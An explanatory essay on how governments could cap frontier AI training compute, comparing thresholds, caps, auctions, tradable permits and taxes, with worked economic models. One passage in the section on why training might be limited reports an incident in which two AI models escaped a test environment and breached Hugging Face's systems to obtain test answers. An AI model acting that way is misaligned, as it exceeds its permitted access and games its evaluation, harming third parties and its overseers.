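# Auctions and Tradable Permits for Frontier AI Training

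## What would it mean to ration the right to train frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build them by running very large computations on specialised chips. A government that wanted to restrict this could cap the total amount of computing that all developers together may use for training, and would then have to decide how to divide it among them. Governments have faced the same problem with other scarce resources. Many auction the right to use radio frequencies, and the European Union issues emission permits that companies buy and sell. No government has yet limited AI training this way, so the evidence on whether auctions or tradable permits would work comes from those other markets, economic models and published proposals.

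### Training runs and their size

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets the weights. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with new batches for weeks or months. Later stages use tasks instead of plain text and reward success. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work, and it can use the same chips.

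Engineers count this computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a run is then a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds):

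100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The same cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and 10^26 in 29 days. Legislators have chosen both FLOP counts as thresholds.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so the known figures are mostly outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Chips and data centres have grown since then, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use well over 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

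### Why limit training at all?

One reason is that the developer collects the revenue from a model while some of the harm falls on other people, so it will take more risk than it would if it bore all of the harm itself. An incident in July 2026 gives a small example. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models were after the answers to a test they were taking, and the damage was slight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, as badly aligned with its developer's intentions, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of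 billions of dollars of damage. That figure is not a measured estimate, but the economic argument does not depend on it.

Competition is the other reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two developers earn 3 each if both go carefully and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both race and end with 2. A rule that made both go carefully would give them 3 each. They can't easily write such a rule themselves, because some useful forms of coordination between companies are, as Amodei noted, legally difficult and would need government support.

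The model's conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 4. If a developer would rather go carefully whenever its rivals do, then the obstacle is trust, and reliable inspection might be enough without any limit on the quantity of training. There is also some evidence that developers lose less by restraint than the model implies. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, and six weeks is a short delay. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators behind three state AI safety laws said they thought coordinated pacing was likely the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

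Neither argument is a reason to limit compute in particular. Harm to outsiders could equally justify liability or a tax, and competition justifies any rule that binds everyone. Compute is attractive because an auditor can measure it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gave this as the appeal of compute rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026.

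### The case against a limit

Slower progress delays the benefits along with the dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, a year's delay means that a great many people die who could have been saved. He still wants slower progress, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The financial stakes are also large, since Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI.

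American companies and officials fear that a slowdown at home would hand China the lead, and the US government has shown little interest in a common international rule. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as part of the American position. The AI Futures Project replied to the fear about China that slowing the US frontier would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). This argument holds for a developer that copies, but it is much weaker for one with its own chips and research.

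Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. A company can run a reckless experiment with little compute and a harmless one with a lot. Some safety research also needs a lot of compute, so a crude limit could restrict the work its supporters most want. The AI Futures Project criticized rules that hold research compute to a constant percentage because they gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. The time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and the models can help with safety work. Amodei similarly thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

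Some critics distrust the people who propose limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race whose speed he proposed to regulate. Karpf was criticizing self-regulation, not regulation in general, but his suspicion also applies to rationing, because a limit on everyone can protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Others would find any ration too generous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described a 2025 open letter, signed by over 50,000 people, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. On that view, a government should not be selling the right to develop it.

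### Thresholds, ceilings, caps and markets

People who discuss "compute limits" often conflate four different things. Suppose four developers would each carry out one training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP this year, for a total of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. If the threshold is 10^26, all four developers must file reports or submit to audits. They may then train as planned, so the total stays at 2 × 10^27.

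A per-run ceiling limits the size of any single training run but not the number of runs. With a ceiling of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no developer may train a model as large as planned. But if four developers each carried out ten runs at the ceiling, their total compute would rise to 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

A compute cap limits the total compute that developers may use or install in a period. A cap of 10^27 would halve the total that the four developers had planned. The cap alone would not prevent larger models, because a developer that acquired the whole allowance could spend it on one run twice the size of any of their planned runs. A government therefore needs a ceiling on each run if it is worried about the most powerful single model, a cap if it is worried about the overall rate of training, or both.

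Cloud companies already sell computing time, renting out chips by the hour to whoever will pay the price. No law fixes the supply, which grows whenever somebody builds another data centre. A training permit is the right to use one unit of capped compute for training. Unlike renting a chip, buying a permit doesn't provide the use of a machine, so the buyer still has to find one.

### Ways to divide a capped total

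Only the cap creates a fixed quantity to share out. Keep the cap of 10^27 FLOP and the four developers.

- Official selection: an agency compares applications and picks. It can weigh things that money does not measure, such as a developer's safety record, but its discretion invites lobbying and favouritism.
- Lottery: chance decides. A lottery is cheap and impersonal, and takes no account of who would make good use of the prize.
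- Equal shares: each developer gets 2.5 × 10^26. If a worthwhile run needs 5 × 10^26, nobody can carry one out. The agency must also decide who counts as a developer, since a company that splits in two would collect twice.
- Free allocation: the agency gives permits away by formula, usually in proportion to past use. A developer with 40% of last year's training gets 4 × 10^26. This softens the opposition of established companies, leaves newcomers with nothing, and rewards anyone who saw the rule coming and trained more beforehand.
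- Auction: the permits go to the highest bidders and the public gets the money. Bids measure what a developer expects to gain, which may be a poor guide to what everyone else gains or risks.

Trading can supplement these methods. For example, a lottery winner with no use for its permits could sell them to a developer that wants them. If the market works well, trading determines who trains models, while the initial allocation affects who gains financially. Cap-and-trade is a system that fixes a total, issues permits adding up to it, and lets holders trade them.

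The method of allocating training rights also affects how easily a government can abuse its power. The AI Futures Project saw an advantage in compute-based slowdowns because they hit all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. That is true of a uniform rule, but a cap offers the same protection only if training rights are allocated impersonally, rather than by officials choosing who gets them.

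### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known compute threshold. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act doesn't cap compute, so a company that meets these duties may train a model with a hundred times as much.

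American legislators have used compute in the same way. California's frontier AI law applies to developers that train above 10^26 operations. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body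 to assess them. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in that group.

The compute figure in the bill determines who has duties. It does not limit how much compute anyone may use, and officials could only raise it. The bill would separately let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals, and the penalty for violations could reach $10 million a day. Such an order would apply to a specific developer and model and require a finding about that model's danger, whereas a compute cap would apply to everyone at all times without such a finding.

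The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of its reported terms limits compute. On the same occasion, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), which would increase the compute available for training.

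China regulates AI services mainly when they reach the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could sway public opinion to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, but the rules do not specify an amount of compute. Amodei's November essay welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments build trust, but it would not limit training in either country.

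### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People inside the industry have also called for some kind of brake. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories were concerned that AI systems may soon do much of the work of designing their successors, faster than people can understand or control the result.

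The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the request as one for the ability to brake if necessary, and added that the signatories disagree among themselves. The request is good evidence that many people who build frontier models want a slowdown to be possible. But it names no particular tool, so it is no evidence that they would accept a cap on compute, let alone an auction of it.

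The AI Futures Project's proposals in response to the letter show how much the letter left open. One option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Neither option limits the total compute used for new capabilities across all companies. Under the first, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double the compute it used for new capabilities without any other company having to reduce its own.

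## Who has proposed compute permits, and how would they work?

If the total number of tradable permits were fixed, a company could expand only by buying permits from another company. Three proposals published in 2026 would create such permits for computing, each for a different activity. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February) would cap the compute used in the riskiest training runs. In *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July), a scenario usually called Plan A, governments cap the production of chips and robots. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January) would restrict inference but not training.

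| | Christoph | AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a permit covers | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Building AI chips and robots | Power for inference |
| Who gets permits first | Developers, at least partly by auction | The highest bidders | Heavy users of compute, free, by formula |
| Trading | Yes | Yes | Yes, and holders may save unused permits |
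| Who enforces | A regulator, with random audits and rising penalties | Each country, while other countries verify | A governing body, with heavy penalties |
| Main aim | Reward safer developers and fund audits abroad | Slow the approach to superintelligence and share the income | Save energy and help smaller companies |

### Permits for training runs

Christoph's proposal, a short article for the World Economic Forum, is the only one of the three that rations training itself. A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of what the model might be able to do. It would then cap the total compute for these runs in a given period and issue permits in units of compute, which developers could trade. Other runs would need no permit.

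The number of permits a developer owed would depend on its safety record as well as on the size of the run. Independent evaluators would examine its safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier, or risk weight:

permits owed = compute used × risk weight

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million (both figures are invented). At a weight of 1, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 500 permits, which cost $500 million. A developer with a weight of 0.8 needs only 400 and saves $100 million, while one with a weight of 1.5 needs 750 and pays $250 million extra. The first developer would therefore be willing to spend up to $100 million on safeguards that lower its weight from 1 to 0.8. This is what Christoph means by turning safety into a cost that companies can reduce. It requires expensive permits and evaluators who can tell good safeguards from bad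 ones. If the cap were so loose that a permit cost $10,000, the same improvement would save the developer only $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier run.

Christoph would not have inspectors watch every run. They would audit at random, and penalties would rise for developers that kept breaking the rules. He wants compliance to be cheaper than evasion, which for a developer that cares only about money comes down to one inequality:

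chance of detection × penalty > cost of the permits avoided

If a developer can avoid buying $500 million of permits and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter it. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would come to $900 million over a 90-day run, which would deter this developer only if the chance of detection was above 56%. These figures also leave out whatever the developer gains from a model it could not have trained legally. Penalties that rise with each violation work on a company that breaks the rules repeatedly, but they don't help much when a developer needs only a single enormous run to overtake its rivals, because it faces only the first and lowest penalty.

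The most unusual part of the plan is its use of the auction revenue. Christoph would spend it on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them, and he suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits so that developers don't have to repeat the process. He reasonably objects that most governments have no say over AI systems that will affect their economies, and that building their own would be ruinously expensive. But frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, which would hold the auctions, and Christoph gives no reason why the United States, for instance, would send the proceeds to Southeast Asia or Africa.

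Christoph acknowledges other difficulties. Compute is not the same thing as harm, developers could split a large run into pieces that each fall below the line, and a government could misuse the monitoring system to spy on private research. He answers that banking regulators already cope with similar problems. They require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and banks try to game the risk weights. He concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing. That may be true, but he offers no model or estimate to support it. A law based on the article would also need a size for the cap, a range for the weights and a scale of penalties, none of which he suggests.

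### Permits for chips and robots

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, is much longer and far more ambitious. It is written as a story with dates. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project announced the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

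In the scenario, governments introduce permits when AI systems begin to run factories. They confine this industry to closely inspected special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much compute the zones produce. A market then divides the permitted production among companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". Each country regulates its own companies and lets the other countries check. A national auction does not solve the harder problem of how countries would agree on their shares of the world total.

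The cap applies to specialised AI chips, not ordinary electronics. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so no phone or laptop would contain one.

A permit in Plan A is permission to build, and a company needs it before the chip exists. Once the chip is running, the permit places no limit on what the company does with it. It could serve customers or train an enormous model. The size of the cap shows how little it would restrict training by itself. Readers quote the scenario as giving the United States a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalent chips in 2032, along with 80 million robots. At 40% utilisation, 5 billion H100s perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP per second:

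5 × 10^9 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^24

Together they could repeat the training of Grok 4, at Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about four minutes.

One reason to cap hardware is that the deal might collapse. Kokotajlo explained in the interview that companies would then start racing again with perhaps ten or even a hundred times more compute than when they stopped, making the race faster and more dangerous than if nobody had ever paused. Plan A's main protection against this is for the two sides to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, and a limit on production leaves less to destroy. The limit also slows the upheaval in the rest of the economy, but the change is still fast. Rodriguez and Cox report economic growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33 in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs a few years later.

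Accounts differ on how fast the scenario would let production grow. Readers quote it as permitting fourfold annual growth in robots and compute, but Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling per year, perhaps because they mean growth of the whole economy. Over three years, fourfold annual growth would multiply production by 64, while annual doubling would multiply it by 8. Growiec and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that the cumulative computing power devoted to frontier models is doubling every six months. That is fourfold growth per year, so the looser cap would barely slow the current pace.

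Plan A also restrains training through other rules. Companies must publish their research, and governments ban runaway AI-driven AI research and agree around the mid-2030s to stop at systems that match top human experts. Officials from different countries bargain over which training practices are too dangerous, and a practice is banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that this process merely gives strong countries better information with which to push others around. The same objection applies to the permits. An auction can divide 5 billion chips among companies, but somebody has to set that cap, and without an agreed procedure for setting it, countries would have to reopen the argument whenever it came up for revision.

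### Where the permit money would go

In the scenario, the US government pays most of the permit revenue to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* puts the first payment at $45,000 per person in 2032. For about 270 million adults, that is roughly $12 trillion a year, or around 40% of today's US economy.

The permits could raise that much on the scenario's own figures. Readers quote a price of about $200,000 for a robot permit. If production had grown fourfold to reach the cap of 80 million robots, 60 million of them would be new that year, and their permits would raise $12 trillion, excluding revenue from chip permits. If the cap instead applied to each year's output, selling all 80 million permits would raise $16 trillion. But the $200,000 price doesn't indicate what permits would sell for now, because a company would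 pay it only if the robot would earn much more than that, as it might in an economy that grows 85% a year and has little use for human workers.

Many readers doubt that this economy will arrive. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic review that doesn't endorse the plan, lists among the ten most common criticisms that its economic projections are too optimistic, that the United States would never agree, and that China wouldn't. The economic criticism matters most for the permits. If companies never wanted to build as many chips and robots as the cap allowed, they wouldn't need to outbid each other, and both the permit price and the dividend would fall to almost nothing.

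Growiec and colleagues, economists interested in inequality, examined the same arrangement. They argue that compute and robot permits, with the revenue shared equally, are equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. Their framework adds up a population's income from capital, human work and AI services, subtracts taxes and adds an equal payment to everyone. A permit fee is treated the same way as a capital tax because both reduce what a machine's owner earns from it.

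In a two-person economy, one person might own all the machines and earn 90 from them, while the other earns 10 in wages. If the government sells the owner permits for 40 and gives each person 20, the owner ends up with 70 and the worker with 30. Income is much more equal, but the owner still has every machine. Growiec and colleagues regard this concentrated ownership as a weakness compared with universal basic capital, a policy of giving everybody a share in the machines. They think that under a tax, a small group of owners would lobby to make the basic income grow more slowly than their profits. They do credit permits with being harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, especially inside closely monitored zones, because the company pays before it builds anything.

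The equivalence holds only for the distribution of money. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how markets set prices and how much people choose to save, and they assume that capital keeps accumulating. Their equations include no quantity limit. So their framework can show who would receive the revenue from Plan A's permits, but not whether the permits would slow anything down, which was their purpose.

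### Allowances for inference

Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Bedi, of the University of Central Florida, worry instead that the race to build ever larger models wastes energy and shuts out universities and small companies. They want to reward efficiency. They exempt training because they believe a cap on all AI computing would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

Inference still uses a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters (weights) takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year answering them, in the same range as the largest training runs.

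Companies that use more than a set number of FLOP would receive free allowances every year, counted in units of power. A company that ran out would have to buy more from another company or pay a heavy penalty. The governing body would not auction allowances, because Bornstein and Bedi expect that AI companies would move abroad to avoid the expense. It would instead use a formula from emissions trading called benchmarking:

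allowances = the company's own FLOP use × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor lets the governing body adjust the result, for example to penalise a company that broke the rules the year before. Dividing the company's allowances by the power it actually needs per FLOP gives F, the number of FLOP it may use without buying more allowances.

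Suppose two companies each used 100 units of compute last year, with a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1. The efficient company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of compute, so its F is 100/0.8 = 125, and it has a surplus to sell. The inefficient company needs 1.25, so its F is 80, and it has to buy or cut back. In this example, the scheme rewards efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi want.

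If both companies double their use to 200, the formula doubles their allowances too, and the total rises from 205 units of compute to 410. A true cap-and-trade system would fix the total first, but here the total is the sum of the allowances companies earn through their own use. Economists call this a tradable performance standard. It rewards a company for using less power per FLOP and lets the number of FLOP grow.

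Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and they think this will reduce total FLOP. The formula doesn't support this, because F depends on the benchmark divided by the company's own power per FLOP, and both fall if efficiency improves everywhere. If both halve, for example, F stays the same. The companies then use less electricity for the same amount of computing, which helps the environment but doesn't limit AI.

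### What their model proves

The paper also contains a proof that rational companies use fewer FLOP under the scheme than without it. In the model, a company chooses an amount of compute, x. More compute reduces its model's errors, which the paper represents as x^(−k), where k is a positive number. Each unit costs a. Without allowances, the company maximises

−x^(−k) − ax

Setting the derivative to zero gives kx^(−(k+1)) = a: the company keeps adding compute until the last unit reduces errors by just enough to justify its cost. Solving for x gives

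x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, this is the square root of 100, so the company uses 10 units.

Now the company receives an allowance F and can buy or sell allowances at a price b. If it sells y units (a negative y means that it buys), it maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F

An unused allowance is worth nothing to the company in this one-year model, so it sells everything it doesn't need and y = F − x. Substituting this in gives

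−x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF

The last term, bF, is the same whatever x the company chooses. It works like a cash gift and drops out of the derivative, leaving

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With b also at 0.01, x is the square root of 50, or about 7.1. Use has fallen by 29%.

The amount of compute a company uses, x, doesn't depend on its allowance, F. A company with an allowance of 5 buys 2.1 more units and uses 7.1. A company with an allowance of 1,000 also uses 7.1 and sells the other 992.9. Companies limit their use because they can't sell the units they use for 0.01 each. A tax of 0.01 per unit would have the same effect on x.

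Somebody has to buy those 993 units, however. Bornstein and Bedi assume that companies can buy and sell any amount at the price b, and they don't derive b from supply and demand. Suppose that all companies are identical and the price settles where total use equals total allowances. Each company then uses exactly F, and rearranging the previous equation gives the price:

b = k/F^(k+1) − a, or zero if this is negative

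With the same values of k and a, the permit price is 0.03 if each company's allowance is 5 units and 0.01 if it is 7.1. At 10 or above, the price is zero because every company already has as many permits as it wants, and companies go back to using 10 units each. The size of the allowance matters because permits have a price only when they are scarce. The theorem assumes a positive price, and therefore scarcity, but the benchmarking formula doesn't guarantee either.

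The same gap affects a second finding, that companies can end up better off under the scheme. With the numbers above, a company gains if its allowance is larger than about 8.3, because the free permits are then worth more than it loses by using less compute. But if all companies are identical, a price of 0.01 requires an allowance of 7.1, which leaves each slightly worse off than before the scheme (−0.212 against −0.2 on the paper's measure). If companies differ, some could still gain at the expense of the less efficient ones.

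Combining the model with the formula creates another difficulty. A company's allowance depends on its past use, so using more this year earns it a larger allowance next year. If each extra unit brings back 0.9 of a unit a year later and the interest rate is 5%, the extra unit costs the company b now and returns about 0.86b in today's money. The company therefore faces only 14% of the intended price, and its use falls from 10 to 9.4 instead of 7.1. The paper's model leaves out this effect because it covers a single year. Anyone who ties free training permits to recent training would face the same problem.

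Covering only inference could even be counterproductive for someone concerned about frontier training. If serving customers becomes more expensive and training doesn't, some companies will move chips from serving to training.

### Limits without trading

Compute-share rules would shift compute from research to customers. The AI Futures Project proposes at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. This is one of a group of proposals for regulating companies now, long before Plan A's chip and robot auctions. The project's members have not settled on the numbers. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave the example of 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, gave an example in November in which research on new capabilities falls from 66%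 of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers.

Dean and Larsen would have each company log the chip-hours, chip type and kind of work for every job on its chips. The company would then weight the hours by chip type, add them up and publish the share that went to each kind of work. They say the basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat, and they propose stronger audits.

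A share rule needs no auction and no agreed total. There are no permits to hoard, and a government could introduce the rule without knowing how much compute its companies have. But the limit on capabilities research grows with a company's stock of chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research is back to its original amount once the company owns 3.3 times as many chips (66/20), which would take about 21 months if its stock doubled every year. Unlike under a permit system, a company with a promising project can't buy unused research time from a rival. A start-up without a product also has no customers to give 70% of its compute to, though it could rent its chips out, or the government could apply the rule only to frontier companies.

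Treaty drafts from people who want to stop frontier development don't use trading either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning dangerous research, while people keep access to today's AI applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records that Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He hoped that trying it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut development down altogether.

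A fixed per-run ceiling leaves nothing useful to trade, because developers need no permit for runs below it and cannot buy one for runs above it. An economist might object that this is wasteful, since the ceiling stops every run above it even though some would be worth far more than others. The economist would be assuming that society should want the most valuable runs to go ahead. Someone at MIRI would expect the highest bid to come from the developer planning the most powerful model, which is the run the treaty is meant to prevent.

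## When is trading better than a tax or an equal limit for each developer?

Economists' confidence in giving permits to the highest bidder comes largely from work on pollution. In the 1960s, regulators mostly told each polluter how much it could emit, while economists recommended a tax equal to the damage that one more unit of pollution causes (a Pigouvian tax). John Dales, a Canadian economist studying the Great Lakes, thought nobody could calculate that damage, and his *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968) proposed a market in pollution rights instead, an early form of cap-and-trade. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020) reports that Dales believed economists could give little help in choosing the total, which was a political decision, but a great deal in carrying it out. Economists can likewise help much more with carrying out a limit on compute than with choosing it.

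### Gains from trade

Suppose that developers A and B value their next unit of compute, after paying for chips and power, at

A: 100 − 10x

B: 60 − 10x

where x is the amount the developer already uses. A unit might be 10^26 FLOP. Without a limit, A would stop at 10 units and B at 6, because beyond that point another unit is worth nothing to them. The government caps the total at 8.

With an equal limit of 4 each, A's next unit is worth 60 to it, while B's last one is worth only 20. If B sells A a little compute at a price of 40, both are better off. They can keep trading until the next unit is worth the same to both:

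100 − 10x = 60 − 10(8 − x), so x = 6

A ends up with 6 units and B with 2. A's two extra units are worth 100 to it and cost 80. B gives up compute worth 60 and receives 80. Each gains 20, for a total of 40. Compared with having no cap, the developers together lose 200 under equal limits and 160 with trading.

The price of 40 also has a mathematical meaning. To maximise the total value V_A(x) + V_B(y) subject to x + y = 8, one attaches a multiplier p to the constraint and finds that

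V_A′(x) = V_B′(y) = p

The multiplier is the value of relaxing the cap slightly, and here it equals 40. A developer that can buy permits at 40 chooses the right amount without knowing anything about its rival's business, and the government doesn't need to know either. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proved that, in general, a competitive permit market meets a fixed limit at the lowest total cost to the companies.

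This holds however the government first hands out the permits, as Tietenberg (2003) explained. If B received all 8 for free, it would still keep 2 and sell 6 to A for 240, so the same training would take place. Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, call this the independence property and warn that it can fail when markets work badly.

A permit market for frontier training might not be competitive enough, because there are only about five large developers. Montgomery wanted many buyers and many sellers, since nothing forces a single buyer and a single seller to settle on the competitive price. A developer might refuse to sell permits to a rival at any price if the sale would let the rival take its customers.

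Competition between the developers also makes the gain of 40 less certain. Some of the extra value to A may be profit it takes from B, which is no gain to society. In *On the efficiency of competitive markets for input quotas*, Sartzetakis (1999) modelled companies that trade permits competitively but sell their products in a market with few rivals. Permits moved to the less efficient company, which then competed more aggressively, and the companies traded more permits than was best for society. He showed that under some conditions officials could do better by allocating the permits themselves.

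### A cap or a tax?

A tax of 40 per unit would have the same effect as the permits. A would use 6 units, B would use 2, and the government would collect 320, the same as from auctioning 8 permits at 40. William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed the tax version for pollution in 1971. According to Berta, they shared Dales's doubts about measuring damage and wanted governments to choose a target politically, then adjust the tax until polluters met it.

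The two policies differ when the government misjudges what compute is worth. Suppose a new algorithm makes every unit worth 10 more to both developers. Under the tax, A now uses 7 units and B uses 3, for a total of 10. Under the cap, the total stays at 8 and the permit price rises to 50. The government could raise the tax the next year, but by then the developers would have trained the extra models.

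In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake costs society less. Applied to AI, his model describes restraint, meaning compute that developers give up. Restraint costs them profit and benefits everyone else by preventing harm. To a close approximation,

advantage of a tax = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the unexpected shock to the marginal cost of restraint, and c is how steeply that marginal cost rises as developers give up more compute. The slope b is how steeply the marginal benefit of restraint falls as they give up more, or equivalently, how quickly the harm from the next unit of compute rises as they use more.

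With σ² = 4, c = 1 and b = 3, the result is 4 × (1 − 3)/2 = −4, so the cap is better. Suppose the shock is equally likely to be +2 or −2. After a shock of +2, developers facing a tax give up 2 fewer units, but the best response is only 0.5 fewer because harm rises quickly with each extra unit. The tax therefore misses the best response by 1.5 units, while the cap, which allows no change, misses it by 0.5. The loss is ½(b + c) times the square of the miss, or 4.5 for the tax and 0.5 for the cap, a difference of 4. A shock of −2 produces the same losses.

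The choice depends on whether b is larger than c. For A and B together, c is 5, because the price rises by 5 for every unit the cap removes. So a cap is better in their case if the harm from the next unit rises by more than 5 with every unit they use.

### Would harm from AI rise steeply?

Harm rises steeply near a tipping point. Weitzman's examples included a river about to become unfit for swimming and a defence that only just neutralises an opponent's offence. In AI, the tipping point might be the amount of training at which models can design their successors without human help, or at which attackers who use AI overwhelm the defenders. If a catastrophe happens once total training passes 9 units, a tax of 40 looks safe until the new algorithm arrives and developers use 10 units, whereas a cap of 8 still keeps training below the tipping point.

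Other harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, may increase roughly in proportion to the amount of training, so that each additional unit of training does about the same damage. If so, the government can charge developers for that damage and let them train more in years when training is worth more.

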